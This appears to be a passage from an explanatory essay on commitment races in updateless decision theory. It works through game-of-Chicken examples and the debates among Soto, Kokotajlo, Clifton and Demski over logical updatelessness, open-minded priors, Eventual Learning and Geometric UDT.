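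Soto doubts that greater intelligence would help agents avoid this problem as it helps them elsewhere. As a system improves, it finds it easier to beat a human at Go but no easier to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves at the same rate. He thinks reaching good agreements is more like playing against a copy, since more capable agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more for themselves. He grants that the first effect might outgrow the second, but regards that as a further assumption that would need defending.

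Soto's rough estimate was that the optimistic view had a less than 50% chance of being right. On that view, most superintelligences would settle on the same high level of updatelessness, could step behind roughly the same veil of ignorance, and would easily reach Pareto-optimal outcomes without falling into commitment races. He based the estimate on his judgement after working on the subject, not on a model. He added that widespread strong updateless commitments, as people currently understand them, would be rather bad news because they would complicate bargaining.

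Competition might remove agents with reckless priors before they met anyone important. Soto compares updateless agents, which stake a great deal on their priors being right, to gamblers who maximise expected wealth. Such a gambler stakes everything on each favourable bet and eventually loses it all, while a Kelly bettor stakes only the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. By this analogy, agents that update might outlast updateless ones.

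The comparison makes sense in Chicken if crashes do lasting damage. Suppose that one driver in twenty has committed to dare and the rest yield to a driver that always dares. A driver that always dares then loses an average of 0.5 per meeting, which is better than losing 1 every time by yielding. But if a crash permanently removes a driver from the game, a driver that always dares has only about an 8% chance of surviving fifty meetings.

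Soto notes, against this, that agents that update may survive every meeting and still lose most of their resources to those who exploit them. He doesn't know which effect would be stronger in AI training, among agents on Earth, or over larger distances. The comparison also counts against updateless agents only when their priors make them aggressive. An updateless driver with a q of 0.2, for example, gives way and stays on the road.

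### How much depends on the prior

The critics have a clear counterexample to the last step of the case for the remedy, which held that haste would help neither attack nor defence among updateless agents. But the same calculation gives different results for different priors:

| A's q | B's q | What the drivers do | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Both dare | −10, −10 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | A dares and B gives way | 0, −1 |
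| 0.2 | 0.2 | Each waits to respond to the other | Not determined |

Only the first pair is certain to crash. In the second row, the drivers avoid a crash because their priors differ, though B might object to losing a point for being more cautious. In the third row, neither driver is determined to dare. Each plans to do the opposite of what the other does, but their policies don't determine who goes first, so the drivers again face the problem of equilibrium selection.

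The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If an agent loses k in a crash and 1 by giving way, it commits when q is below 1/k. When a crash is twice as bad as giving way, the agent will commit even if it thinks there is a 49% chance that the other already has, but when a crash is a hundred times as bad, a chance of just over 1% is enough to deter it. Updateless agents should therefore be most cautious about the worst conflicts, provided that their priors give the risk more than a negligible probability.

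An agent might also suspect that the other reasons the same way it does. Let r be the probability that B will make the same choice as A, and suppose B otherwise responds to A's policy as before. If two drivers who both hold back get −0.5 each, A does better by holding back whenever r is above about 9.5%. Two agents who each saw even a 10% chance that they were alike in this way would therefore not crash. Demski mentions the earlier hope that such reasoning would lead updateless agents to cooperate, but thinks this doesn't work out without further conceptual breakthroughs. Part of the difficulty is that an agent has to judge how alike the two are before it has examined the other.

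The argument refutes the claim that not updating is enough by itself to stop the race, but it doesn't show that updateless agents will usually race or usually crash. That depends on how many of them start with priors like those in the first row, and nobody has good evidence about this. Soto says it is unclear how common such priors would be, and thinks most thinking about strategy is probably safe. He worries that an agent might notice the race very early, while its opinions about other agents are still badly wrong, and commit before it can correct them.

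The people who developed updateless decision theory (UDT) have become less confident in it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) listed the extension of commitment races into logical time among several unsolved problems, and was not sure that UDT was even on the right track. Demski called the race to be most meta only one possible intuition about what UDT is meant to be, and said that a more useful one might generalise better. He still thought it worth being updateless about observations of the world, but being updateless about the results of computation no longer seemed to him to make sense. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently because he suspected that there was no clear division between them.

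## Using one's computations but not one's observations

Demski's uneasy position in 2019 amounts to a compromise where an agent stays updateless about what it observes but updates on what it computes. A commenter on Soto's 2024 essay proposed the same thing with fewer reservations, calling it the natural place to draw the line. The commenter argued that such an agent never has a motive to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races should "bottom out in a reasonable way", and that it still cooperates in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in real life.

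In a Newcomb-like problem, someone decides how to treat an agent by predicting what it will do. Suppose a lender will advance $1,000 to anyone it expects to pay back $1,100, although no court would enforce the debt, and a borrower can turn the money into $1,500. A borrower who updates on having the money will keep it all. A lender who is a good judge of people foresees this and refuses the loan. A borrower with empirical updatelessness repays because repaying looked like the better policy before the loan arrived, so it gets the loan and makes $400. It can still use everything it has computed. The player who receives a blackmail letter is in a similar position, because the letter's arrival is also an observation.

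The compromise also answers one of Demski's complaints about updateless agents, that they can't learn which equilibrium they are in. He noted that this learning might consist only of logical updates. The imaginary rounds of fictitious play are computations, so an agent could run as many as it liked and use the results without updating on anything it saw on the road.

### Losing the bet on a digit

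The commenter accepts that this agent will lose in the logical version of counterfactual mugging, but thinks such situations are rare. If they turned out to be common, the agent could bind itself in some other way, such as by building another agent that pays.

An argument from the discussion that led to Nesov's digit game suggests that, with some predictors, a player who updates might not incur the loss. Suppose the player's rule is to calculate the digit, then pay if it is odd and refuse if it is even. Suppose the predictor tests players by running them through the real calculation. If the digit is odd, the simulated player finds this out and pays, so the real player gets the prize. If the digit is even, the player refuses and loses nothing.

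Nesov's predictor defeats this rule because it asks what the player would have done on an even digit when the digit is really odd. To find out by simulation, it would have to give the player a false result, and few people or programs have a reason to test anyone that way. But a predictor might withhold the prize without any elaborate simulation, because it knows that the player refuses requests for money it can't get back. So the argument makes the bad case look less common but doesn't rule it out.

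People also disagree about why anyone would treat the digit like the coin. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written about commitment races, suspects that some people are drawn to logical updatelessness because they think of an agent as an algorithm that runs in many possible worlds. An agent that sees itself this way might sensibly decline to update even on the first digit of pi. DiGiovanni finds this bizarre and thinks that algorithms are just abstractions people use to describe physical processes. Dai replied that he had treated agents as algorithms because he saw no other way to make decision theory well defined, but admitted that he didn't know how to apply the idea to humans, who can't read their own source code. If DiGiovanni is right, paying on the coin and refusing on the digit is less arbitrary than it looks.

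### A commitment seen and a commitment worked out

Under this compromise, a driver's choice in Chicken depends on how it learns of the other driver's commitment. Suppose driver A updates on its computations but not its observations, and has worked out that two drivers in a hundred will throw out their steering wheels whatever A's policy is. The other 98 read A's policy first and throw out their wheels only if A would then swerve.

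If A plans to swerve when it sees a driver throw out the steering wheel, every driver throws one out and A gets −1. If A plans to dare anyway, 98 drivers keep their wheels and swerve, and A crashes with the other two, for an average of −0.2. So A plans to dare. If it then sees B throw out its wheel, it still dares because it doesn't update on observations, and B loses ten points by announcing its commitment.

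In the earlier fog example, A learns of B's commitment only by running B's program. Suppose A has had this program in memory from the start and has always taken it for granted as a fact about the world. The output then comes from computation alone, so A uses it and swerves, and B gets 0.

In an intermediate case, B's program arrives by post on the morning of the drive. A observes the program by reading it, then computes what it does by running it. A's policy has to cover every program that might have arrived, and if A dares against programs that dare, 98% of designers will send one that gives way. Daring is therefore still worth −0.2 on average, and A dares even after running the program and learning for certain that daring will cause a crash.

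| What A knows about B from the start | What A then learns | A's choice | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how drivers in general behave | Sees B throw out its wheel | Dares | −10 |
| Only how drivers in general behave | Receives B's program, runs it and finds that it dares | Dares | −10 |
| B's program | Runs it and finds that it dares | Swerves | 0 |

The compromise protects A from a commitment that A thinks could have been otherwise, but not from one that follows from what A already takes as given. An exploiter would therefore prefer to be a program that A can derive by thinking, perhaps one simple enough for any reasoner to come up with. In acausal bargaining, where the parties never communicate, each has to derive the other in roughly this way.

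Even the announced commitment is only partly safe. A's figure of two in a hundred came from thinking about drivers, and A updates on its thinking. If more thought raised the figure to twenty in a hundred, planning to dare would be worth −2 and A would plan to swerve instead. Drivers who can read its policy would then throw out their steering wheels in front of it.

### Where observation ends

Soto first replied to the commenter that no sharp line separates the two kinds of information. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* argues that there is no clear boundary between statements that are true by meaning alone and those that depend on how the world is. In Quine's picture, people test their beliefs against experience together, as a connected web, and could in principle revise any of them, even logic. Soto wasn't sure this would cause trouble in practice, and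 for the sake of argument he was willing to assume that all the superintelligences that matter would sort information the same way.

The commenter didn't see a problem even without that assumption. Given a prior over universes and a channel for observations, one can define an agent that updates on its internal calculations but not on what comes through the channel. Agents that distinguished observations from computations differently could discuss the edge cases.

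Another participant instead classified information as logical if an agent with unlimited computing power could have worked it out, and as empirical if the agent would still have had to observe it. Such an agent could compute any digit of pi, but it would have to look at a coin to learn how it landed.

Both tests are clear, but they sometimes give different results. Suppose the player in the digit game reads the digit from a pocket calculator. By the channel test, the display is an observation because it reaches the player through its eyes, so the player ignores it and pays, though it would have refused if it had calculated the digit in its head. By the unlimited-computing test, the digit is a logical fact however the player learns it, so the player updates and refuses in both cases. An AI system that sends calculations to other machines would constantly face this question.

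The choice of test also matters in Chicken. Suppose A has B's program in memory but hasn't run it, and then sees B throw out its steering wheel. Under the channel test, A has learned this only by observation, so A dares without updating on it. Under the other test, A updates and swerves, because it could in principle have deduced that B would do this.

A remark from the early discussions of the digit game also blurs the line between computations and observations, because it makes calculation look much like reading an instrument. Even a proof may contain a mistake, so an agent's mathematical knowledge comes from a particular event, such as checking a proof or pressing some buttons, which could have gone differently. In the example, a player has used a method that fails once in a trillion times. It must decide what to do in a counterfactual situation where it has only an old calculator, which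 is wrong one time in ten and shows a different answer. According to the updateless analysis, the player should follow the old calculator in that situation.

Another analysis of updateless decision theory (UDT) writes the outcome W as a nested computation:

W = C(A(O()))

Here O is the process that produces the agent's observation, A is the agent, which turns the observation into an action, and C is everything that turns the action into an outcome. A sees only O's output, but it may already know some of O's code. O may also contain a copy of A, as it would if B's program ran A before deciding whether to throw out its wheel. According to the analysis, agents in these problems have never been perfectly updateless, because they already know the problem they face, and this knowledge may include facts about O.

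In the Chicken example, A's choice depends on whether B's program is part of A's starting knowledge or something A learns later, and somebody has to decide which. The commenter is right that specifying a prior and an observation channel is enough to separate the two. But this doesn't show that the separation is the right one, and two designers could reasonably give the same agent different priors. Communication would help only if the agents could talk before an opponent exploited the difference in priors.

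### A race without observations

Kokotajlo's objection applies even if empirical and logical evidence can be cleanly separated. He raised it while discussing the proposal by Macé and colleagues to revise the prior as new possibilities come to mind. He thought that scrubbing away an agent's empirical evidence while keeping its logical evidence would remove only the empirical form of the problem. Bounded agents have to build up hypotheses and more coherent priors over time, so their reasoning will probably still lead to a race even if they never update on an observation. He said he had reached this view in conversation with Demski before he wrote *The Commitment Races problem*.

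Imagine that each driver spends the night before the game in a windowless room with a copy of the other's program. B thinks for an hour, decides to dare and makes itself unable to reconsider. A thinks until dawn and works out that B has committed to daring. Because A updates on its computations, it plans to swerve. B gets 0 and A gets −1, although neither has observed anything since the evening. If A had expected this, it might have tried to stop thinking before B did. But if both stop early and decide to dare, they crash.

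This also casts doubt on the claim that clear thinking never leaves the agent worse off. Suppose A has B's program but hasn't run it, and thinks there is a 2% chance that it will dare whatever A does. Suppose also that B's designer can foresee whether A will run the program, and writes one that dares if A will run it. A expects a payoff of −0.2 from daring without running the program and −1 from running it, so A would be better off not running it.

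A defender can answer that B broke the rule. An agent that updates on its computations doesn't commit to ignoring later ones, so if both drivers follow the rule, neither can win by stopping its reasoning early. That seems right, but it requires agents to refuse commitments that may look profitable to them. The commenter's remedy for logical muggings makes that refusal harder to maintain. An agent that would build a successor to pay on an even digit, because the bet looks good before it has calculated the digit, could also build a successor that always dares, because daring looks good before it has studied the other driver.

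Soto raises a related objection to that remedy. The agent has to choose its commitment before it has thought much about anything, so the commitment may be a bad one. He grants that an agent could avoid this problem if it knew exactly which situations to expect. If it knew that the only relevant game was one particular bet on a digit, it could commit to accepting that bet and still learn the digit for every other purpose. But an agent usually doesn't know this much about what it will face.

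Still, Kokotajlo finds it plausible that being updateless about empirical but not logical matters eases the problem somewhat, though he wished he understood it well enough to explain why. One likely reason is that it makes threats and displays less useful. An exploiter can no longer win just by throwing out its steering wheel in plain view, at least while A thinks unyielding drivers are rare. It has to predict A's reasoning and make sure A discovers the commitment through that reasoning, which is presumably harder.

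Another reason is that the damage is smaller when the defence fails. Two logically updateless drivers may crash even though both know what is coming. If only one of them updates on its computations and finds out in time, it swerves and loses one point instead of ten. This lopsided result may be part of what the commenter meant by a race bottoming out in a reasonable way, though the comment doesn't explain the phrase.

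### Agents that keep the advantage

Even if the line were clear, Soto doubted that all other agents would give up the apparent benefits of exploiting those who update on logic. The commenter asked why it mattered if some agents were "running around being updateless about logic" and what game Soto had in mind when he called this a problem of equilibrium selection.

One way to answer is to treat the choice of decision rule as a game. Suppose two agents who both update on their computations settle their disputes by tossing a coin they can both see, so that each gets −0.5 on average. If a logically updateless agent that always dares meets one of them, it gets 0 and the other gets −1. If it meets another agent like itself, each gets −10. These are the payoffs of Chicken with ε = 0.5, so the agents face another game of Chicken when they choose their rules.

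An agent in this game gains by switching to logical updatelessness if it is sure that everyone else updates on logic. Soto therefore said that he would update on logic too if he were very sure that all other agents did so and had robust ways to deter exploitation. He thought it conceivable, but not very probable, that superintelligences would converge on such a convention, since they might start from quite different priors and make commitments before their beliefs converged. He also didn't think they could rely on the correct decision theory to pick the nicest equilibrium, because they might disagree about what is nice and would need a decision theory to choose a decision theory.

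The commenter could accept all this and still favour the compromise. Giving way loses one point and crashing loses ten, so an agent that expects to meet many stubborn opponents may prefer to be exploited now and then. But other agents may notice that it gives way to commitments it can deduce, which would give more of them a reason to make such commitments. If Soto is right that most deliberation is safe, thinking would seldom harm the commenter's agent, but a logically updateless agent would also seldom need its extra protection.

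### Estimating what an ideal agent would choose

An agent may have an alternative to using all its computations or ignoring some of them by a fixed rule. JesseClifton, a co-author of *Open-minded updatelessness*, is sympathetic to what he calls the ideal reflection principle, which says that a bounded agent should act on its expectation of the expected utilities an ideal agent would calculate. If the agent thinks an ideal agent would be updateless, it should estimate the expected utility that a full calculation from the prior would give each policy.

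For example, suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that the full calculation would value daring at −0.2, and a 30% chance that it would value daring at −3. A's estimate for daring is then

0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−3) = −1.04

and A should swerve for −1, though only just. Further thought may change the 70% and the 30%, so A is using its computations. It uses them as evidence about which policy is best from the prior, and the discovery that B will dare doesn't automatically make A give way.

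JesseClifton adds that the calculation should include the value of different policies for handling reasoning and logical learning. The ideal agent might therefore recommend ignoring some kinds of computation, which the commenter's rule never does. He admits it is very unclear how an agent should form beliefs about what an ideal agent would calculate, but thinks this is just as unclear if the ideal agent updates. He also doesn't regard empirical updatelessness as a burden, and when another writer called it unfortunate, he asked why.

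This approach avoids the most obvious way of giving in to a deduced commitment, but the same difficulty may arise at another step. To estimate the value of daring from the prior, A has to judge how B's designer would have responded to A's policy. If A has already run B's program and found that it dares, A has to decide how much weight to give that result. This is close to the question of which parts of its knowledge an updateless agent should use when it evaluates policies from the prior.

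### The missing bargaining case

The commenter asked Soto for a bargaining example showing why an agent needs logical updatelessness. Soto agreed that counterfactual mugging in its usual form won't be common. But he thought that equivalent situations might arise in bargaining between several agents, because some priors would lead agents who naively did what looked best into commitment races. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because Soto's discussion of bargaining read more like a demonstration that logical updatelessness can lead to terrible decisions than a case where an agent would need it.

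Nobody in the thread gave an example. Soto replied that he was short of time and might write up the result after discussing it in person.

The fog version of Chicken is perhaps the closest thing to a convincing example. A loses a point there because it updates on a commitment it has deduced, and a logically updateless policy of daring would have done better if B's designer had foreseen it and responded to it. But this requires that A has B's program from the start, that B's designer can predict A's reasoning, and that B isn't one of the drivers who dare regardless. AI systems that can read each other's code might meet the first two conditions more often than humans do. If B does dare regardless, the two crash, which leaves A nine points worse off than if it had given way. A convincing example would have to show that opponents who respond to A's policy are common enough to make up for those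 crashes, and that A could know this before studying them.

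## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

The drivers in these examples have assigned some probability, even if a poor one, to everything that mattered. A bounded agent's prior can have a worse fault if it leaves out a possibility altogether. A board-game player may not know that a crucial rule exists until it comes up halfway through a game. Macé and colleagues give the example of an AI system that commits before it has thought of an idea of fairness that its bargaining partners hold. Their proposal, open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent repair its prior when it discovers such an omission, but the agent still does not update on ordinary evidence.

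### Why the agent needs a new prior

Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a possibility that one's prior left out. Conditioning, the standard rule for learning, can't handle this. Suppose an agent has thought only of X and Y, is certain that one of them is true, and then thinks of a third possibility, Z. X and Y already share all the probability, and conditioning only moves probability among possibilities that already have some, so Z would stay at zero. The agent has to write a new prior that covers all three.

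An agent might prepare for this by reserving some probability for "everything I have thought of is wrong". One sceptical reader of the proposal similarly suggested that an agent which knows its model is imperfect should be more cautious. The authors agreed that an agent should include such a catch-all, and that it might prevent some rash commitments. But once the agent has thought of Z specifically, it still has to decide whether to judge its plans by the old prior or a new one.

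Philosophers disagree about what the new prior should look like. A popular rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the old possibilities. If X was twice as probable as Y before, it stays twice as probable, however much probability Z receives. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that discovering Z may itself be a reason to favour X over Y. Macé and colleagues don't settle this, and their model takes a method for setting priors as given. They borrowed the word "open-minded" from the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, whose open-minded Bayesianism de Heide (2021) describes in *Bayesian learning* as a logic that can take in new statistical hypotheses during learning.

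### Keeping the plan or revising it

Time 0 is the moment an agent goes updateless. Macé and colleagues describe three ways the agent can treat what it becomes aware of later.

A closed-minded agent keeps to the plan it made at time 0 and ignores the discovery. This makes it consistent over time, but the authors consider it clearly undesirable if the prior left out something important. If a newly discovered rule forbids the planned move, the agent can't follow its plan and needs another way to choose, such as adopting the closest policy that the rules allow.

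An ex-ante optimal agent ("ex ante" means "judged from beforehand") works out what prior it should have had at time 0, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

An unexploitable agent does the same, unless revising its policy would let an adversary profit from having caused the discovery. In that case, it keeps the old policy.

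### A predictor that Alice had not conceived of

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with Alice's game against the predictor. This time she knows only the normal kind of predictor and has never thought of the crazy one, which always dares. She therefore plans to dare no matter what she sees, and is certain that the predictor will swerve.

In the example, the predictor unexpectedly dares, which makes Alice think of the crazy type, though she might also have wondered whether she had seen correctly. Despite its name, this type includes predictors that dare by mistake or have misread her. In a real negotiation, it would more likely be a reasonable agent that had committed to a principle of fairness she hadn't considered.

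Alice's policy now has to cover three situations, because what she does may depend on what she is aware of as well as on what she sees:

- The predictor swerves.
- The predictor dares, and she has still not thought of the crazy type.
- The predictor dares, and she has thought of it.

Alice dares in the first two. In the third, let p be the probability that she now thinks she should have assigned to the crazy type at time 0. The ex-ante optimal Alice swerves if p is above 1/10, the same threshold as for an Alice who had known about crazy predictors all along.

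Alice's choice now depends on p. If she divides her prior equally among the types she can think of, p is 1/2, daring is worth −5, and she swerves. This equal split is meant as an unrealistic illustration. A more sensible Alice might consider what processes, such as evolution, could have shaped the predictors she might meet, and how often those processes would produce one that likes to crash.

The difference from ordinary updating is easiest to see when p is small. Suppose Alice decides she should have given the crazy type a probability of 5%. A normal predictor that expected her to dare would have swerved, so this one's daring looks like proof that it is crazy. If Alice conditioned on what she saw, she would swerve however small p was, and every normal predictor would then dare against her. The open-minded Alice uses the surprise only to enlarge her prior. Under that prior, her expected payoff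 is −0.5 from daring and −1 from swerving, so she dares.

### Daring on purpose

At p = 1/2, a normal predictor reads Alice's policy and finds that she will swerve once she has thought of the crazy type. So it dares, she thinks of the crazy type, and she swerves. The predictor gets 0, which is better than the −1 it would have got by swerving against a closed-minded Alice.

| What Alice does once she is aware of the crazy type | Her payoff against a normal predictor | Her payoff against a crazy predictor | Her expected payoff at p = 1/2 |
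|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if some adversary's best policy is to make the agent aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have done under its earlier plan. Alice meets this definition because, against the normal predictor, she loses a point that she would otherwise have kept.

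The unexploitable Alice follows the first row. Normal predictors swerve for her, and she crashes into crazy ones. When p is above 1/10, swerving is the only ex-ante optimal choice and daring is the only unexploitable one, so no policy has both properties. When p is below 1/10, daring has both. More generally, ex-ante optimality and unexploitability conflict when a discovery changes the agent's best policy in a way that benefits the adversary, and the change leaves the agent worse off in worlds where the adversary caused the discovery but better off on average across all worlds.

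The authors prefer the ex-ante optimal version and think the other gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. Their view is hard to dispute at p = 1/2, since Alice gives up one point to a cheat to save nine against a crazy predictor. But if only one predictor in fifty is really crazy, she would lose 0.2 on average by always daring, while with her revised prior she loses 1 every time. Under the proposal, she should use the prior she ought to have had, but this helps only if she can work out what that prior is.

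The sceptical reader complained that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, because a commitment deters others only if it will stand. The authors conceded that their agent sometimes loses value to exploiters, but replied that it gains more than it loses by the prior it now endorses. The table supports them, since the −1 in the second row already accounts for the normal predictor's bolder behaviour. The reader also said that the actual mix of normal and crazy opponents was missing, which seems a fair complaint.

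Open-minded agents may also have reason to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues name three conditions, at least one of which they think must hold before such an agent would want to become closed-minded:

- Staying open-minded takes more computing power.
- The agent expects that it would come to hold beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.
- Others respond differently to a closed mind, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and therefore makes a more effective commitment.

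The last of these could restart the commitment race. If other drivers can read a closed mind more easily, each driver gains by closing its own first.

### Shaping what others are aware of

Kokotajlo made a more direct version of this objection. If agents keep rebuilding their priors as they become aware of new possibilities, they can influence one another's priors. An agent that behaves unexpectedly may cause the others to add that behaviour to their priors and give it a substantial probability. They will then conclude that they should have planned to accommodate it from the start, and will accommodate it. Any agent that foresees this has a reason to commit to something outlandish before the others do. Kokotajlo thought this was simply the commitment races problem again.

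He acknowledged that a rebuilt prior might be harder to influence than beliefs that respond to every observation. An agent's behaviour wouldn't change the other agents' priors at all if they had already conceived of it. He found this plausible and wanted someone to work out how much of the problem it solves.

Co-author Jesse Clifton didn't see why this kind of exploitation was objectionable. He argued that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, she would have wanted to swerve and normal predictors would have taken advantage of it, so discovering them late leaves her no worse off. Kokotajlo asked how this differed from ordinary exploitation. He said that someone who gives in to threats attracts threats and may end up wishing they had never been born. It is no comfort to them that they would have planned to give in if they had known from the start that the threat was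 coming.

Clifton answered that Kokotajlo had changed the condition, since his own claim was about an Alice who had always known that crazy predictors were possible, not one who was sure that this predictor would dare. He asked whether Kokotajlo thought an agent should never swerve, however probable it considered the crazy type. Kokotajlo asked what the proposal achieves if others can still threaten an agent and rely on its awareness growing. Clifton replied that agents that fear thinking too long may commit on the basis of a poor prior, and open-mindedness lets them think of more possibilities without giving up what they gained by being updateless. He added that open-mindedness gives others an incentive only to make the agent aware of things it would have wanted to be aware of in advance.

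The first answer improves on closed-mindedness. Commitment races push agents to commit hastily, and a hasty commitment does less damage if the agent can correct it when it discovers what it missed. Clifton is also right that Alice would swerve whenever p is above 1/10 if she had a full account of the possibilities, whether she had it at the outset or acquired it later.

His second answer compares Alice with a fully aware version of herself, but an exploiter can choose which possibilities to bring to her attention. Suppose Alice spreads her prior evenly over every kind of predictor she can think of, and at first knows of only one ordinary kind. An exploiter dares, which makes her think of the crazy kind. She gives it probability 1/2 and swerves. Now suppose there are eleven ordinary kinds, all of which would swerve for a driver that always dares. If she had thought of them all, she would have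 given the crazy kind 1/12 and dared. The exploiter gains by showing her the crazy kind without mentioning the other ten ordinary kinds. Alice would still have wanted to know about the crazy kind, along with all the ordinary ones.

A better rule for setting priors might avoid this mistake. But an agent whose awareness grows gradually can still pass through stages where it knows just enough for others to exploit it. Even complete awareness wouldn't end the race, since two fully aware drivers can each put the risk at 5% and still crash.

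### Possibilities discovered by calculation

Macé and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with logical uncertainty. They leave open how an agent should set priors over logical propositions, what logical counterfactuals mean, and whether and how an agent should update on logical evidence. They would also like agents that discover better principles for setting logical priors to be able to revise theirs, but add that such principles may not exist.

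Trying to clarify Kokotajlo's worry, Clifton gave the example of an agent that faces a bet like the one on a digit of pi and might become aware of a proposition at the same moment it learns a proof of it. Under the proposal, the agent would ask what probability it would have assigned to the proposition had it been aware of it from the start, but nobody knows how to assign that probability. Clifton regarded this as a problem for every theory that relies on logical priors. Another reader thought these questions should be addressed first because so much depends on the answers.

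The omission matters for commitment races because bounded agents discover many possibilities by thinking. Suppose driver A runs driver B's program in the fog and finds that it dares no matter what, which A had never imagined a program might do. A learns both that this type of driver is possible and that B is one. An open-minded agent should use the first fact to revise its prior and ignore the second when choosing its policy. But to revise the prior, A must judge how common such programs are, and its only example is the one it is supposed to ignore.

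### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski doubted in 2019 that updateless decision theory (UDT) was the ideal, and later took up the idea of open-mindedness. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a variation on counterfactual mugging in which the prize is $10,000. A week after the player pays the $100, the predictor returns with the same offer and explains that it is using the same coin toss. It intends to return every week forever.

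UDT pays every time, because each week's offer is worth $4,950 when judged from the prior, no matter how often the predictor comes. After a hundred weeks, the player has paid $10,000 to benefit a world in which the coin landed differently. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. But some people who replied were happy to keep paying, and one observed that the example was much like a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example persuades only those who already share the intuition.

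He found another case more persuasive. An agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will find itself in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. The agent is in fact on Earth and will never meet these lizards. If their reward is large enough, an agent following UDT will refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth that it would otherwise have accepted. An agent that updated would dismiss the lizards once it saw that it was on Earth, but the UDT agent still gives Lizard World a weight of 50%.

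Few people would choose that prior, but agents need broad priors to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior contains many odd worlds. A reader suggested that worlds rewarding an action might cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski accepted that he had overstated the danger, but doubted that everything would cancel. He concludes that when people say UDT "solves" a decision problem, they assume the agent's prior already matches the problem, and a real agent would have to learn this.

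As a possible remedy, Demski describes a condition called Eventual Learning. Let Pₙ be the beliefs an agent would have after updating on everything up to time n. At time t, the agent follows UDT using Pₙ as its prior, with n = f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind t but must grow without limit. For example, let f(t) be t/10, rounded down, with time in weeks. If a player learns in week 1 how the coin landed, it pays in weeks 1 to 9 and refuses from week 10 onwards. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, the player would go on paying, because its prior would always predate the latest toss. Demski offers Eventual Learning mainly to show how UDT can fail to learn, and doesn't firmly endorse it.

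This goes further than the original proposal. JesseClifton pointed out that he and his co-authors had in mind two reasons for revising a prior: becoming aware of new possibilities and reflecting on the principles for setting priors. The weekly player has known from the start that the coin could land either way, so it never becomes aware of a new possibility and will keep paying for ever unless it changes its principles.

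Eventual Learning can still give drivers a reason to race to commit in Chicken. Suppose driver A uses the same ten-week rule, initially thinks that few drivers are committed to dare, and meets B in week 20. If B committed to dare in week 1, A's prior now includes that fact, and A swerves. If B committed in week 15, A's prior still treats the matter as open, and A dares. B therefore does better by committing early, because the lag protects A only against recent commitments.

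A commenter on Demski's essay objected, much as Soto did, that no one can tell in advance which updates are safe, since an opponent might punish an agent for updating on anything, including its opinion of its own prior. Demski replied that an agent could accept such offers a limited number of times, to get some of the benefit of not updating without sacrificing too much in any one world. The commenter answered that this spreads the choice over several decisions and leaves each one as hard as before.

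Demski's strongest argument imagines designers who want an AI system to use UDT with the human prior. They have narrowed that prior down to two candidates but can't tell which is right, although the system will be able to. If one candidate would lead to disaster by the standards of the other, the designers should surely want the system to learn which is correct and act accordingly. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still finding out which prior they endorse.

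One objection to this view is that any agent that updates will want to rewrite itself as one that doesn't, so partial updating will not last. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that UDT itself would last. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results about when several versions of UDT would keep their properties over time. Demski had already said that such results would always rest on assumptions, and that it was useful to ask which assumptions those were.

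### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent that updates on some things needs a way to decide how much weight to keep on worlds it now believes are unreal. Demski's 2024 essay suggested treating those worlds as parties to a negotiation. In his toy calculation, the predictor will visit five times over the same coin, and the player starts with $500. The player chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches, as in the Nash bargaining solution. The product is highest when the player pays twice, which leaves $300 in one branch and $20,500 in the other. UDT would have paid on all five visits.

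*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns this suggestion into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and takes an updating agent's policy as the default if the hypotheses can't agree. It then looks for the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this default, so no hypothesis ends up worse off than if the agent had updated.

In Demski's example, a system thinks it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows. It will soon find out which, and rainbows are slightly easier to make. If the utility function under each hypothesis also counts what happens in the world where the other is true, a system using UDT makes rainbows in both worlds, even after learning that humans value puppies. Under Geometric UDT, the system makes whatever humans turn out to value, because no departure from that default would be better under both hypotheses. One reader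 replied that making only rainbows was correct on those assumptions.

Demski acknowledges that the rule breaks down when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product of gains is always zero, and the rule can't favour even a change that would help every other hypothesis. If the agent's set of hypotheses is broad enough to include the opposite of each one, no change benefits them all.

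In Chicken, the rule appears to take away most of what Alice gained by being updateless. Suppose she has two hypotheses, one that the predictor is normal and the other that it is crazy and always dares. An updating Alice swerves when the predictor dares, so the default is worth −1 under both. Always daring would raise this to 0 under the first hypothesis but lower it to −10 under the second. Since Alice can't do better than −1 against a crazy predictor, the rule excludes any policy that might have her dare in return, even if she considers a crazy predictor extremely unlikely. She could dare only as part of a wider bargain that offset the loss under the second hypothesis with a gain under that hypothesis in some other game. Until then, every normal predictor can dare against her, and she will swerve.

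## Fairness rules that make early commitment unprofitable

Predictors dare against Alice because they gain by it, and Yudkowsky's remedy is to remove that gain. An agent decides what share of a bargain would be fair, and responds to any greedier demand so that the demander gains less than it would have by asking for the fair share. If nearly everyone did this, nobody would gain by committing early to a greedy demand, whether or not they updated on their own computations.

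### Refusing just often enough

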